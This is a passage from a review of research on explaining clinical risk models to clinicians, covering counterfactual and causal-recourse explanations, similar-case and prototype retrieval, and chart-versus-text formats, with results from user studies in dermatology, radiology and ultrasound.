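2. It takes one of these donors and replaces the current patient's entire record of one feature, such as breathing rate, with the donor's. It runs the model again, then tries the same swap with each of the other features.
3. It keeps the swap that lowers the predicted risk most, and looks for the next best one.
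4. It stops when the prediction crosses the threshold.
5. It repeats the process with other donors and shows the best result.

"Best" means the lowest value of:

loss = (max(0, τ − p))² + λ × max(0, k − δ)

Here p is the model's probability for the target class, and τ is the target for that probability, which Ates and colleagues set at 0.95. The number of swapped features is k, and λ sets the size of the penalty for swaps beyond δ. They set δ at 3, so the first three swaps add no penalty.

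Every reading in the explanation comes from a real record, so the software can't invent a breathing rate. It can still create an impossible patient, because it may combine the donor's calm breathing with the current patient's failing lungs. *M-CELS* (2024), which proposes a rival method, criticises CoMTE for replacing whole series when smaller changes would do. On a ward, a whole series includes yesterday's readings, which no treatment can change.

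### The oxygen example

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed CoMTE explanations to 39 nurses and physicians at two American health systems. The model being explained predicts deterioration within 24 hours, like the software on the invented ward. It resembles eCARTv5, a warning score used in hospitals, but is an LSTM, an older type of neural network for data that arrive over time. The researchers trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions. They drew the donors from a random sample of 100 of those patients and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of risk.

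One published example plots four of a patient's measurements as blue lines and the donor's values as red dotted lines. The donor had a slower heart rate, slower breathing and higher blood pressure, and was receiving a lower concentration of oxygen. Replacing all four of the patient's measurements with the donor's would move the patient out of the top 5% for risk.

The first three are signs of the patient's condition. The fourth, oxygen, is a treatment that a nurse can turn down in seconds. Like vasopressors, it is given mostly to sicker patients, so high oxygen was presumably associated with deterioration in the training records. If a nurse turned it down, the model would receive a lower reading next and its risk estimate might fall at once. The patient's blood oxygen would also fall. Her heart and breathing would probably then speed up and raise the estimate again, but by then she might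 have come to harm.

Few clinicians would withdraw oxygen from a gasping patient because of a dotted line. Moderate cases are more worrying, because reducing oxygen is often good practice. Staff do it every day as patients recover, and too much oxygen can be dangerous, particularly for some people with chronic lung disease. "Lower oxygen" on a screen would therefore look far less absurd than the claim that asthma protects people with pneumonia.

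The display is also true and useful if a clinician reads it as describing a different patient, one who *needed* less oxygen, had a slower heart rate and breathing, and would be in less danger. The clinician could then take the red lines as signs of recovery to watch for. But the display doesn't show whether a dotted line marks a sign to watch for or a setting to change.

The study can't show which reading the clinicians made, because none of them had to decide what to do about the oxygen. They ranked the five features that best indicated high risk, before and after each explanation, and rated their trust and understanding. Counterfactuals did modestly well on those ratings, but of the 23 written comments about them, 15 were negative and only 4 were positive. Of the 24 comments on attributions, 15 were positive.

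### Working out what an action would do

Algorithmic recourse is a set of actions that someone, such as a bank customer, could take to reverse a refusal. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that an ordinary counterfactual is a poor guide to these actions, because changing one thing in the real world changes others.

In their example, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, for a total of $200,000. In an ordinary counterfactual, he would qualify if his salary were $100,000 or his savings were $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of what they earn, so a rise of $10,000 would also add $3,000 to his savings. That rise would be enough for him to qualify, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, whereas the ordinary counterfactual required a rise of $25,000.

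Knock-on effects can also cancel the change. Suppose the woman with pneumonia breathes one breath a minute faster for every 2% of oxygen that staff take away:

breathing rate = u − ½ × oxygen

Karimi and colleagues would calculate the effect of cutting her oxygen in three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: use her current readings to work out u, which stands for everything else that affects her breathing, such as the state of her lungs. Since 28 = u − 25, u is 53.
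2. Action: set her oxygen to 30%.
3. Prediction: work out what follows. Her breathing rate becomes 53 − 15, or 38.

The lower oxygen takes 10 points off her estimated risk, but the ten extra breaths add 10 points back, so the estimate is still 30% and she is now struggling for air. The counterfactual "The alert would not have fired at 30% oxygen" was true only if her breathing stayed the same. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the inputs an explanation lists is guaranteed to produce the patient it describes only if those inputs don't affect any others. This condition is almost never met in a human body.

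They also distinguish things that can change from things that anyone can change directly. Their example of something that can change only indirectly is a credit score. Lactate is similar on a ward, since it falls when the patient improves but clinicians can't set it directly. Even a drug that acts on a measurement rarely fixes it at a chosen value. Karimi and colleagues point out that injected insulin adds to the body's own regulation rather than replacing it.

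A causal model of the inputs still isn't enough to make recourse safe for patients. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, object that Karimi's approach, like ordinary counterfactuals, aims only to change the prediction. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid and turns away those classed as infected. An infected visitor could take cough drops to suppress a cough and get in, while remaining just as infectious. Sedating the woman with pneumonia would likewise change the prediction without treating her illness, and a method that targets only the score would not rule it out.

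König and colleagues therefore put the outcome itself into the causal model and score each action by:

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 | do(a), x)

Y = 1 means a good outcome, x is what was known about the person beforehand, and do(a) means that somebody carries out action a rather than just observing it. The software searches for the least burdensome action that makes a good outcome likely enough. The right antibiotic would probably do that, but a sedative would not.

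| Method | Do the other inputs respond to the change? | What does the search try to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | No | The prediction |
| Karimi and colleagues' recourse | Yes | The prediction |
| König and colleagues' recourse | Yes | The outcome |

König and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, where researchers can know the causal structure. A hospital would have to estimate from incomplete records how each possible treatment affects deterioration in patients like this one. If it succeeded, the doctor could look up those estimates and would have little need for an explanation of the risk score.

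Easier fixes exist, but they have drawbacks. Developers can remove treatments from the model's inputs, as the makers of the Sepsis ImmunoScore did. König and colleagues warn that inputs people can manipulate may also be highly predictive, so removing them could make the model less accurate. Developers can also keep an input but prevent the explanation from suggesting changes to it. Lending tools already do this with age, because applicants can't become younger. In Brown and colleagues' example, a rule against changing treatments would have removed the oxygen line from the display, but "slower breathing" would remain, and a clinician might try to achieve it with a sedative.

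Ignoring causes can also damage the model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) analyses lenders whose advice leads applicants to game the system, for instance by opening dummy credit card accounts. The model's predictions get worse, and the advice stops working once the lender retrains the model. Hospital staff have much less reason to game a risk score, although a ward under pressure to reduce its alerts would have some reason to.

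The ordinary counterfactual is the right tool for finding errors in the data behind a decision. König and colleagues distinguish advice on how to act from information that helps someone contest a decision, and the second kind has to be true to the model. Wachter and colleagues likewise want people to use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. If a nurse had typed 82% oxygen instead of 28%, "The alert would not have fired with less supplied oxygen" would lead the doctor to the error, and she would correct the number without changing the patient's oxygen.

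### Do people take a counterfactual as a causal claim?

People often use counterfactuals to talk about causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, describe an earlier experiment about a runner who sprains an ankle, takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and loses the race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of another without that side effect than if the alternative would also have tired her. Judging the cause seems to involve imagining what would have happened otherwise, which is what a counterfactual explanation describes.

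Tešić and Hahn's first experiment tested whether counterfactual explanations change beliefs about the world. They recruited 93 members of the public online and asked them to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group was told nothing about AI. A second was told about a fictional AI system that used nine factors to predict salaries and had predicted less than £30,000 for Tom. A third was also given a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Some factors, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay, while others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from higher pay.

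Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor went with a higher salary, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it:

- Learning about the AI's prediction made people think the factors were better predictors of salary. Adding the counterfactuals had no significant further effect (p = 0.36).
- Learning about the prediction had no significant effect on recommendations (p = 0.74). Adding the counterfactuals raised them (p < 0.001), and the pattern appeared across the factors.

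People who saw the counterfactuals became more willing to recommend action, but not significantly more convinced that the factors predicted pay. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed causal beliefs. This is the best evidence available here, and it comes from a question close to the one a doctor faces when deciding whether to act.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, it asked for recommendations, which don't quite measure beliefs. Someone might suggest an office plant while thinking it almost certainly useless, because it's cheap and the computer's output mentioned it. Second, the counterfactual group had more information. The prediction group was told that they did not know how much each factor mattered to the system, while the counterfactual group was told that each factor alone would have changed the system's answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from hearing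 that a factor matters, which a feature attribution would also convey. The experiment didn't include attributions, so it can't show that counterfactuals are more misleading than attribution bar charts.

In the second experiment, Tešić and Hahn tested a remedy. They told people that AI systems capture correlations, which aren't necessarily causal, and this weakened the effect of the counterfactuals. Such a warning is very easy to add to a screen.

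It is uncertain how much of this applies to clinicians. Like everyone else, they use counterfactuals to make causal claims, such as "if we had started antibiotics sooner, she would have lived." But they have studied the difference between a sign and a cause, and they know far more about breathing than most people know about what determines pay. That knowledge should protect them best when the causes are familiar. It may protect them less when the explanation involves something doctors often treat, such as sodium or blood pressure, because "a higher blood pressure would have changed the prediction" sounds like a treatment plan. The salary experiment gives some reason not to rely on common sense alone, since most people presumably already knew that office plants don't raise salaries.

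Counterfactuals can also affect reliance. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on an AI system more when it gave counterfactuals as a range of values than when it gave no explanation. Counterfactuals with a single value had no significant effect, and the benefit of the range disappeared when the researchers hid important features. To a doctor, a range such as "a breathing rate between 12 and 20" might look like a textbook normal range, and so even more like a treatment target.

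Any test of clinicians' causal beliefs should include the warning. Researchers could show clinicians the oxygen display with and without it, and ask whether they would turn the oxygen down. Researchers should ask again after a few weeks of daily use, because the warning may stop working by the two-hundredth alert.

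## What do similar past cases convey to a clinician?

Unlike a counterfactual, which describes a hypothetical patient, an example-based explanation describes real ones. On the invented ward, the screen for the woman with pneumonia reads "Of the ten most similar past patients, three deteriorated." How much a clinician can learn from this depends on how the software measures similarity and which patients it shows.

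### How software finds similar patients

The usual method is nearest-neighbour retrieval:

1. The software turns every past patient into a list of numbers, such as oxygen and breathing rate, and does the same for the new patient.
2. It calculates the distance between the new patient's list and each of the others.
3. It sorts the past patients by distance and shows the closest few, called neighbours, with their outcomes.

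The software can measure distance as it did for counterfactuals, dividing differences in oxygen by 5% and differences in breathing rate by 2. The woman is on 50% oxygen and breathing 28 times a minute. Take two past patients:

| Past patient's illness | Oxygen | Breathing rate | Distance from the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 40% | 24 | 10 ÷ 5 + 4 ÷ 2 = 4 |
| Heart failure | 50% | 27 | 0 ÷ 5 + 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

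The patient with heart failure is by far the closer match. He was breathless because fluid had built up in his lungs, so he needed a drug to clear it, and an antibiotic would not have helped. The software hasn't malfunctioned, because diagnosis isn't one of its inputs and the two patients may well have had the same risk of deteriorating, even though they needed different treatment.

With images, a neural network produces the numbers. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, worked with magnified photographs of skin. They trained a network to diagnose the photographs, then took the 2,048 numbers that it computes for each one just before its answer. They compared two photographs by cosine similarity:

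similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₂₀₄₈b₂₀₄₈) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, and it gets lower as their proportions differ more. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96.

Researchers often can't tell which visual feature a given number represents, so a doctor can see that two photographs look alike without knowing whether the software matched them for that reason. In this study, the average similarity was 0.667 between photographs with the same diagnosis and 0.601 between photographs with different diagnoses. The difference is statistically solid but small, so a typical search will return some photographs of the wrong disease.

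The software can also use the most similar photographs to estimate the probability of a diagnosis. If four of the five closest matches show melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, it gives melanoma a probability of 0.8. With 16 matches, this method detected skin cancer about as well as the network's direct predictions. The study did not test any clinicians. MetaOptima, which offers clinicians a retrieval tool, funded the work.

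A prototype is a case, or part of one, that a model learns during training to use as a reference point. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted ProtoPNet, a prototype-based model, to estimate a foetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. The model measures how closely parts of the new image resemble parts of its training images, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results to get its answer. The comparisons are part of the calculation, whereas ordinary retrieval can run after a prediction without affecting it.

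That should make prototypes more faithful, if the screen shows enough of them. The model Nicolson and colleagues studied had 65, too many to display. They removed the small weights and retrained it until four prototypes accounted for an average of 80% of its reasoning, compared with 42% in the original version. Designers also use "prototype" more loosely for a textbook example of a diagnosis, which may have played no part in the model's calculation.

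### Precedent without a contrast

Examples suit the way doctors already think. Research cited in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (2021) found that physicians include cases and examples in their own explanations. *Mind the gap* (2026), a review of image retrieval, describes how radiologists who are unsure about a scan look for precedents in textbooks, online, in their hospital's archive or by asking colleagues. Software could improve on this habit. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) reports that recent cases tended to sway radiologists most, while an AI system drew on every case in its training.

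A past case is useful only if someone established what was wrong with that patient. Otherwise, even the closest visual match can mislead. *Mind the gap* calls for diagnoses confirmed by a tissue sample, a genetic test or an equally reliable method, along with records of what happened next.

Even perfect records of similar past cases wouldn't show the doctor what makes patients deteriorate. To learn whether fast breathing matters, she would have to compare patients who breathe fast with similar patients who don't. But the system shows her only patients who breathe fast, because fast breathing is one of the features it used to match them to her patient.

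A clinician shown ten similar past cases will naturally wonder why three patients deteriorated and seven didn't. Perhaps the seven received antibiotics within an hour and the three waited until evening. If the software has no record of the timing, all ten look interchangeable. She might attribute the difference to luck, or to something the screen does show, such as the three being a little older.

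Showing which treatments the ten similar patients received would help less than it seems. Suppose four of them received a second antibiotic, including all three who deteriorated. The drug would look dangerous, but doctors probably gave it to the patients who worried them most, as they do with vasopressors. A list of similar cases can show that three in ten deteriorated, but it cannot establish a causal claim, such as that earlier antibiotics would have saved three in ten.

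### Which cases reach the screen

The same records can give the doctor quite different impressions of the woman's risk:

| Rule for choosing cases | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| The ten nearest patients | Three deteriorated and seven did not |
| Only those of the ten whose outcome fits the alert | Three patients, all of whom deteriorated |
| The five nearest with each outcome | Five deteriorated and five did not |

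All three displays are accurate about the patients they include, but they convey different things. The first conveys doubt, while the second conveys agreement, as though every precedent supported the alert. A developer could innocently produce the second by asking for cases "in support of" the prediction. The third would look equally balanced whether the patient's risk was 5% or 90%, because the rule fixes the count in advance.

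The first is the most informative, but a doctor can still misread it. Three in ten is above the 20% that triggers the alert, yet a doctor may be reassured that the other seven patients were fine. Following the majority can miss many cancers. In one of the skin photograph collections that Tschandl and colleagues used, a rule that called a lesion malignant only when at least half of its 16 neighbours were malignant caught 52% of melanomas. Lowering the requirement to a quarter caught 84%, but also caused more false alarms.

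Ten is also a small sample, so a doctor could see one patient in ten deteriorate, or five in ten, when the underlying risk is the same. If 30% of patients like this woman deteriorate, a random ten will include one or none who deteriorate about 15% of the time, and five or more another 15%.

### Did examples make people more accurate?

Similar past cases helped beginners identify skin conditions in *How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images* (Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins, 2018). Sixteen graduate students with no medical expertise had a ten-minute tutorial and then sorted photographs of skin into four diagnoses. For half of the photographs, they also saw the 15 nearest matches from a collection of 1,021. Accuracy was 51.6% without the matches and 60.9% with them. For seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, accuracy appeared to fall from 29 correct answers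 out of 80 to 19, although the difference was not significant. Sadeghi and colleagues suspect that the collection held too few examples of it. If so, the search would have returned mostly other diseases.

Tschandl and Rinner led a much larger experiment, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), and found no such gain. The 302 participants, mostly dermatologists or dermatologists in training, chose among seven diagnoses, first alone and then with support from ResNet34, an older neural network. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the model's probability for each diagnosis, but did not improve when they saw similar images.

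The software showed the four closest images of each diagnosis, 28 in all, regardless of the probability the model gave that diagnosis. Participants who saw the probabilities knew which diagnosis the model ranked highest, while those who saw the images had to work out the diagnosis by eye. Because the two groups received different information, the comparison doesn't establish that doctors do better with numbers than with pictures.

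Another result from the same experiment suggests that the content of the support mattered. Participants who saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve either, because that number didn't distinguish between the seven diagnoses. Sadeghi's students, by contrast, saw matches that the software had not balanced by diagnosis, so they could count how many had each label. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive, and Tschandl and Rinner allow that another form of retrieval might work.

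Examples also did worse than boxes drawn on the image in a 2022 online experiment with chest X-rays in the United States. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with advice that was said to come from an AI system. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice and the explanations, and made two of the eight recommendations wrong. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw the X-ray beside a typical image of the suggested diagnosis.

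| | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical image |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Only the difference in the first row is significant, but wrong advice was rare enough that the experiment could have missed a real difference in the second. Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the results can't show whether a typical image is better or worse than no explanation.

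Here too, the explanations differed in content, since a box shows where to look in this patient, while a typical image shows what the disease looked like in someone else. When the advice correctly identified a broken rib, 64% of physicians who saw a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those who saw another person's broken rib. This was one case out of eight, but the difference is what one would expect if the physicians mainly needed help finding the break. The typical image was equivalent to the second row of the ward table with only one patient, and it always matched the advice, even when the advice was wrong.

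Nicolson and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because their participants saw the same predictions with and without the explanations. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They did this alone, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and its prototypes, with at least a day between stages. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate. It fell to 14.3 when the prototypes were added, but this further drop could easily be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

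Even this design leaves some doubt about what effect the examples had. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The explanations also combined prototypes with heat maps, which the participants had never used to analyse images.

### Speed of agreement and trust

Examples take time to review. In the skin experiment, participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a case with similar images and 4.6 seconds on one with probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on. In the X-ray experiment, physicians spent about 23 seconds on correct advice when it came with a typical image and about 19 seconds when it came with a box.

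In the X-ray experiment, physicians also came into line with the advice faster with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The paper interprets this as reliance without checking. But some of the speed may come from boxes making the advice quicker to check, since a physician can look inside the box, see the break and agree. This explanation is harder to defend when the advice was wrong.

The X-ray results give no sign that examples protect doctors from bad advice by making them think harder. Physicians who saw typical images took longer over wrong advice but still reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time.

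Self-reported trust hardly changed in any of these studies. The students felt more confident with similar images, but did not trust them significantly more than the image searches they had done before. The X-ray physicians found the advice about equally useful with either explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found no significant difference in trust between AI advice with examples and an ordinary clinical score.

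In the foetal-age study, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 when prototypes were shown, again a difference that could be due to chance. Reliance didn't change significantly either. The average weight of advice was 0.65 without prototypes and 0.71 with them. Both are far above the usual 0.3 or so, perhaps because sonographers normally measure the head and have no training in judging age by eye.

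Those averages conceal large differences between people. Agreement in this table means that the participant's estimate fell within the model's range, which was usually about two weeks wide:

| Participant | Agreement without prototypes | Agreement with prototypes | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | 7.1 days lower |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | 7.1 days lower |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 days higher |
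| 8 | 97% | 69% | 4.4 days higher |

Participant 0 wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved "my level of trust and understanding". Participant 8 wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Participant 6, who had agreed with the model every time, thought proof of its accuracy was enough explanation.

Several complaints were about how similar the examples were. One participant said the highlighted areas often bore no relation to the test image. Another couldn't understand why some examples came from pregnancies at a completely different stage. The model's design may be partly responsible, because Nicolson and colleagues let a single prototype count towards several ages, assuming that foetuses of different ages share useful features. A match that contributed to the model's calculation could therefore still look like a mistake to a sonographer.

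The participants who said the explanations had helped were generally the ones whose estimates had improved. But the participant whose error rose most, by 4.6 days, made no complaint and wrote that it had been interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit, although with ten participants only a very strong predictor would have stood out.

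## Does putting the same content into words change how it is received?

When the advice was right, physicians reading X-rays did better with a box than with a typical image, but the box also showed them where to look. Comparisons between charts and written rationales have the same problem, because the two usually differ in content (the facts they report about the model or the patient) as well as presentation (whether those facts appear as a chart, a heat map or sentences). If doctors follow a rationale more often than a chart, either difference could be the reason.

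The woman on the invented ward had a score of +6 for lactate. Someone could put that bar into words in several ways:

| Sentence | How its content differs from the bar's |
|---|---|
| "Lactate raised the estimate by 6 points." | It doesn't |
| "Lactate was one reason for the high estimate." | It leaves out the size |
| "With a normal lactate, the estimate would have been 6 points lower." | It makes a different claim about the model |
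| "Her lactate is high, so her tissues may be short of oxygen." | It adds medical knowledge and leaves out the model |

Only the first sentence would fairly test the effect of wording. The third subtly changes the content, because a SHAP score is an average over every order in which the inputs could be added. Changing lactate while all the other readings stay the same is only one of the cases in that average, and it might lower the estimate by 2 points or by 12. A sentence that explained the averaging properly would be hard to read on a busy ward, so a readable one is likely to change the content too.

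### The same scores as a chart and as text

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, avoided this difficulty by using a score that is easy to put into words. An occlusion score is the change in the prediction when one input returns to a baseline value and the others stay as they are:

occlusion score for input i = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline value)

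They applied it to QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex. In one invented case, a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has difficulty swallowing has an estimated 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. Her score for difficulty swallowing is 30.8 percentage points, so without that symptom the estimate would be about 1.1%.

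The occlusion scores for the six features on which she differs from the baseline add up to about 108 points, more than three times her whole risk. This happens because the features strengthen one another's effects in the model. Removing any of the main ones removes a large part of the risk, so the total includes the same points several times. Her SHAP scores would add up only to the difference between her estimate and the baseline patient's. A SHAP chart and an occlusion chart can therefore list the same features but show very different numbers.

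Everyone in the study saw SHAP charts. Half also saw occlusion charts, and the other half saw the occlusion scores as text, in lines such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". The occlusion chart and the text had the same introductory paragraph, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of presentation. Rago and colleagues did not include a text version of the SHAP scores because they thought any readable version would misrepresent the method.

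The analysis covered 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, who rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10. The table gives the estimated differences, with an asterisk where the difference is significant:

| Comparison | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion chart compared with SHAP chart | +0.04 | +0.51 |
| Occlusion text compared with SHAP chart | +0.80* | +0.67* |
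| Occlusion text compared with occlusion chart | +1.06* | −0.09 |

In both groups, only the text did significantly better than the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues suggest that a preference for text may explain the whole advantage of occlusion scores. The last row supports this for the public, who rated the same scores about a point clearer in words.

The medical students' ratings don't support the idea that putting the same content into words changes how it is received. The students rated the occlusion text and the occlusion chart almost equally, and both about half a point or more above the SHAP chart. One of those gaps was significant and the other narrowly missed significance, but that is weak evidence that words made the difference. The direct comparison of text and chart, in the last row, is also the least precise because different people saw each format. For the students, its 95% confidence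 interval runs from −0.97 to 0.79, which leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction.

Trust ratings were even less favourable to text. The students trusted the occlusion chart significantly more than the SHAP chart. They also gave it a higher average trust rating than the text (6.03 compared with 5.66), but that difference could easily be chance. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, but not significantly more than the occlusion chart.

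The study measured both how clear participants felt the explanations were and whether they understood them. To test understanding, participants had to pick which of four definitions described what the percentages meant. The students were right about 39% of the time for occlusion scores and 24% for SHAP scores, where guessing would give 25%. The public did no better than chance on either. This test pooled the occlusion charts with the text, so it can't show whether words helped. Most of the students could not identify what the numbers meant, although they had typically rated their understanding at between 6 and 7 out of 10.

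The text can be misread in two ways. A doctor could take "increased this risk by 30.793%" to mean that the symptom raised the risk by about a third, from 24.4% to 31.9%, but the model's estimate without the symptom is 1.1%, not 24.4%. She could also take it as a causal claim, although difficulty swallowing is a sign of this cancer, not a cause. The introductory paragraph refers to the "predicted risk", but the line about swallowing uses only "this risk". The study included no questions about causes, so it is unknown whether anyone read the line as a causal claim.

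### Attributions and counterfactuals in sentences

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, did roughly the opposite, varying the content while keeping everything in words. Eight physicians from two German hospitals read about ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had fainted, had an epileptic seizure or had a psychogenic seizure, which can look like epilepsy but has a psychological origin. A Bayesian network, a model that links risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities, predicted the diagnosis. Templates then turned its explanations into arguments. For a patient who had fainted, they went roughly like this:

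| Type of argument | What it tells the physician |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Because the episodes happen only when the patient is upright, and lying down helps, this was very likely a faint. |
| Counterfactual | If the episodes had clear triggers and varied a lot as they went on, a psychogenic seizure would be the likeliest diagnosis. |
| Exclusion | Because there are no clear triggers and the brain recording shows no sign of epilepsy, an epileptic seizure is unlikely. |

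The counterfactual and exclusion arguments each had a second sentence about the remaining diagnosis.

The physicians found the attributions the easiest to understand and the most plausible. The most likely reason is the content, because two findings that support a diagnosis are easier to take in than a description of how the patient would have looked with a different illness. A preference for text can't explain the result, since all three explanations were text.

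The sentences differed in other ways, however. An attribution was one sentence with two findings, while the others had two sentences and up to four findings. If the model's most important features weren't on a list that medical experts had approved for that diagnosis, the researchers also replaced them in the attribution with less important ones from the list. This would make an argument more plausible but less faithful to the model. The word "because" probably didn't make the attributions popular, since the exclusion arguments also began with it and did about as badly as the counterfactuals. It's hard to say how large any of the differences in ratings were, because there were only eight physicians and the paper shows their ratings only as box plots.

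Most of the physicians would not have used any of the three to explain a case to a colleague, even though their own explanations were often built the same way, by listing symptoms or ruling out other diagnoses. In interviews, they raised two problems that better phrasing would not have fixed. They said they had no information about how reliable the system was or how certain its predictions were, and they disliked getting the same types of argument for every patient, however simple or difficult the case.

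These arguments also contain no reference to the model, so a physician asked whether "this was very likely a faint" is plausible will judge whether it makes medical sense, not whether it describes how the model reached its prediction.

### Text that adds medical reasons

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how text affects practising clinicians' decisions. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians with experience of prescribing blood products before surgery made decisions about short written cases before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice showed results only, results with SHAP, or results with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Participants accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation.

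The measure of acceptance was weight of advice, and the averages by seniority were:

| Clinicians | Results only | With SHAP | With SHAP and a clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences between versions were significant for faculty (senior staff) and residents (doctors in specialist training), but not for fellows, who have usually finished that training. In the surgical departments, the differences were small and non-significant, with averages of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58.

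These changes are large, particularly among the senior doctors, who initially gave the advice the least weight, but the experiment does not show that wording caused them. The clinical explanation included an interpretation of what the results meant for the patient, which a SHAP chart does not provide. No version only restated the SHAP scores in sentences, and none gave the clinical explanation without the chart. The increase from the second version to the third could therefore have come from easier reading, extra medical reasons or simply more text. If the extra medical reasons caused it, the doctors were responding to evidence rather than authority.

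The questionnaire results are mixed on whether the clinical explanation was easier to read. Agreement that the system was easy to use rose from 3.60 out of 5 with results alone to 3.94 with SHAP and 4.17 with the clinical explanation. Agreement that it was unnecessarily complex hardly changed, at 1.97, 1.97 and 1.94.

Outside medicine, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) found smaller effects from adding text to visual explanations. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol (since superseded), described images of SHAP charts, heat maps and other explanations. The text raised the 128 participants' self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People who had seen the fewest such explanations before gained the most, which fits the difference between the public and the medical students in Rago and colleagues' study.

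The text may have added content here too, because the language model also received background material about each scenario. Language models that write radiology rationales without a chart to describe are even less constrained in what they include.

Words can also help people read a chart, as the brief explanation of SHAP values did for the cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. Many of them praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. A paragraph would lose that advantage, since readers can compare six bars at a glance but have to read six numbers one by one.

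### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how written explanations affect clinicians' decisions when the AI's advice is wrong. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The advice named one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The written explanations came from a model that the researchers had trained on sentences from real radiology reports. The model's design was older than that of today's large language models.

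Three radiologists judged whether the advice was right, and separately rated how accurate each explanation was. The two can come apart. An explanation may correctly describe a shadow on the lung even though the shadow isn't pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues named the four combinations:

| | Less accurate explanation | More accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing | Misleading |
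| **Right advice** | Confusing | Convincing |

Averaged over all the cases, none of the four displays made participants significantly more accurate than the others. The differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong:

- When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both.
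- When the advice was wrong but the explanation was fairly accurate, text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree than no explanation did.
- When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than with heat maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both.

All three results fit a simple pattern in which text made people more likely to agree with both correct and incorrect advice from the AI, which helps in the first case and does harm in the second. Overall, they agreed 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average with the other displays.

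The pattern is less certain than it looks in the list, because some of the effects were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. One effect that remained significant was the benefit of showing text and a heat map together when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice (the revealing and convincing cases). Before the correction, participants in those cases were 7.1 points more accurate with both than with text alone, and 6.3 points more than with no explanation.

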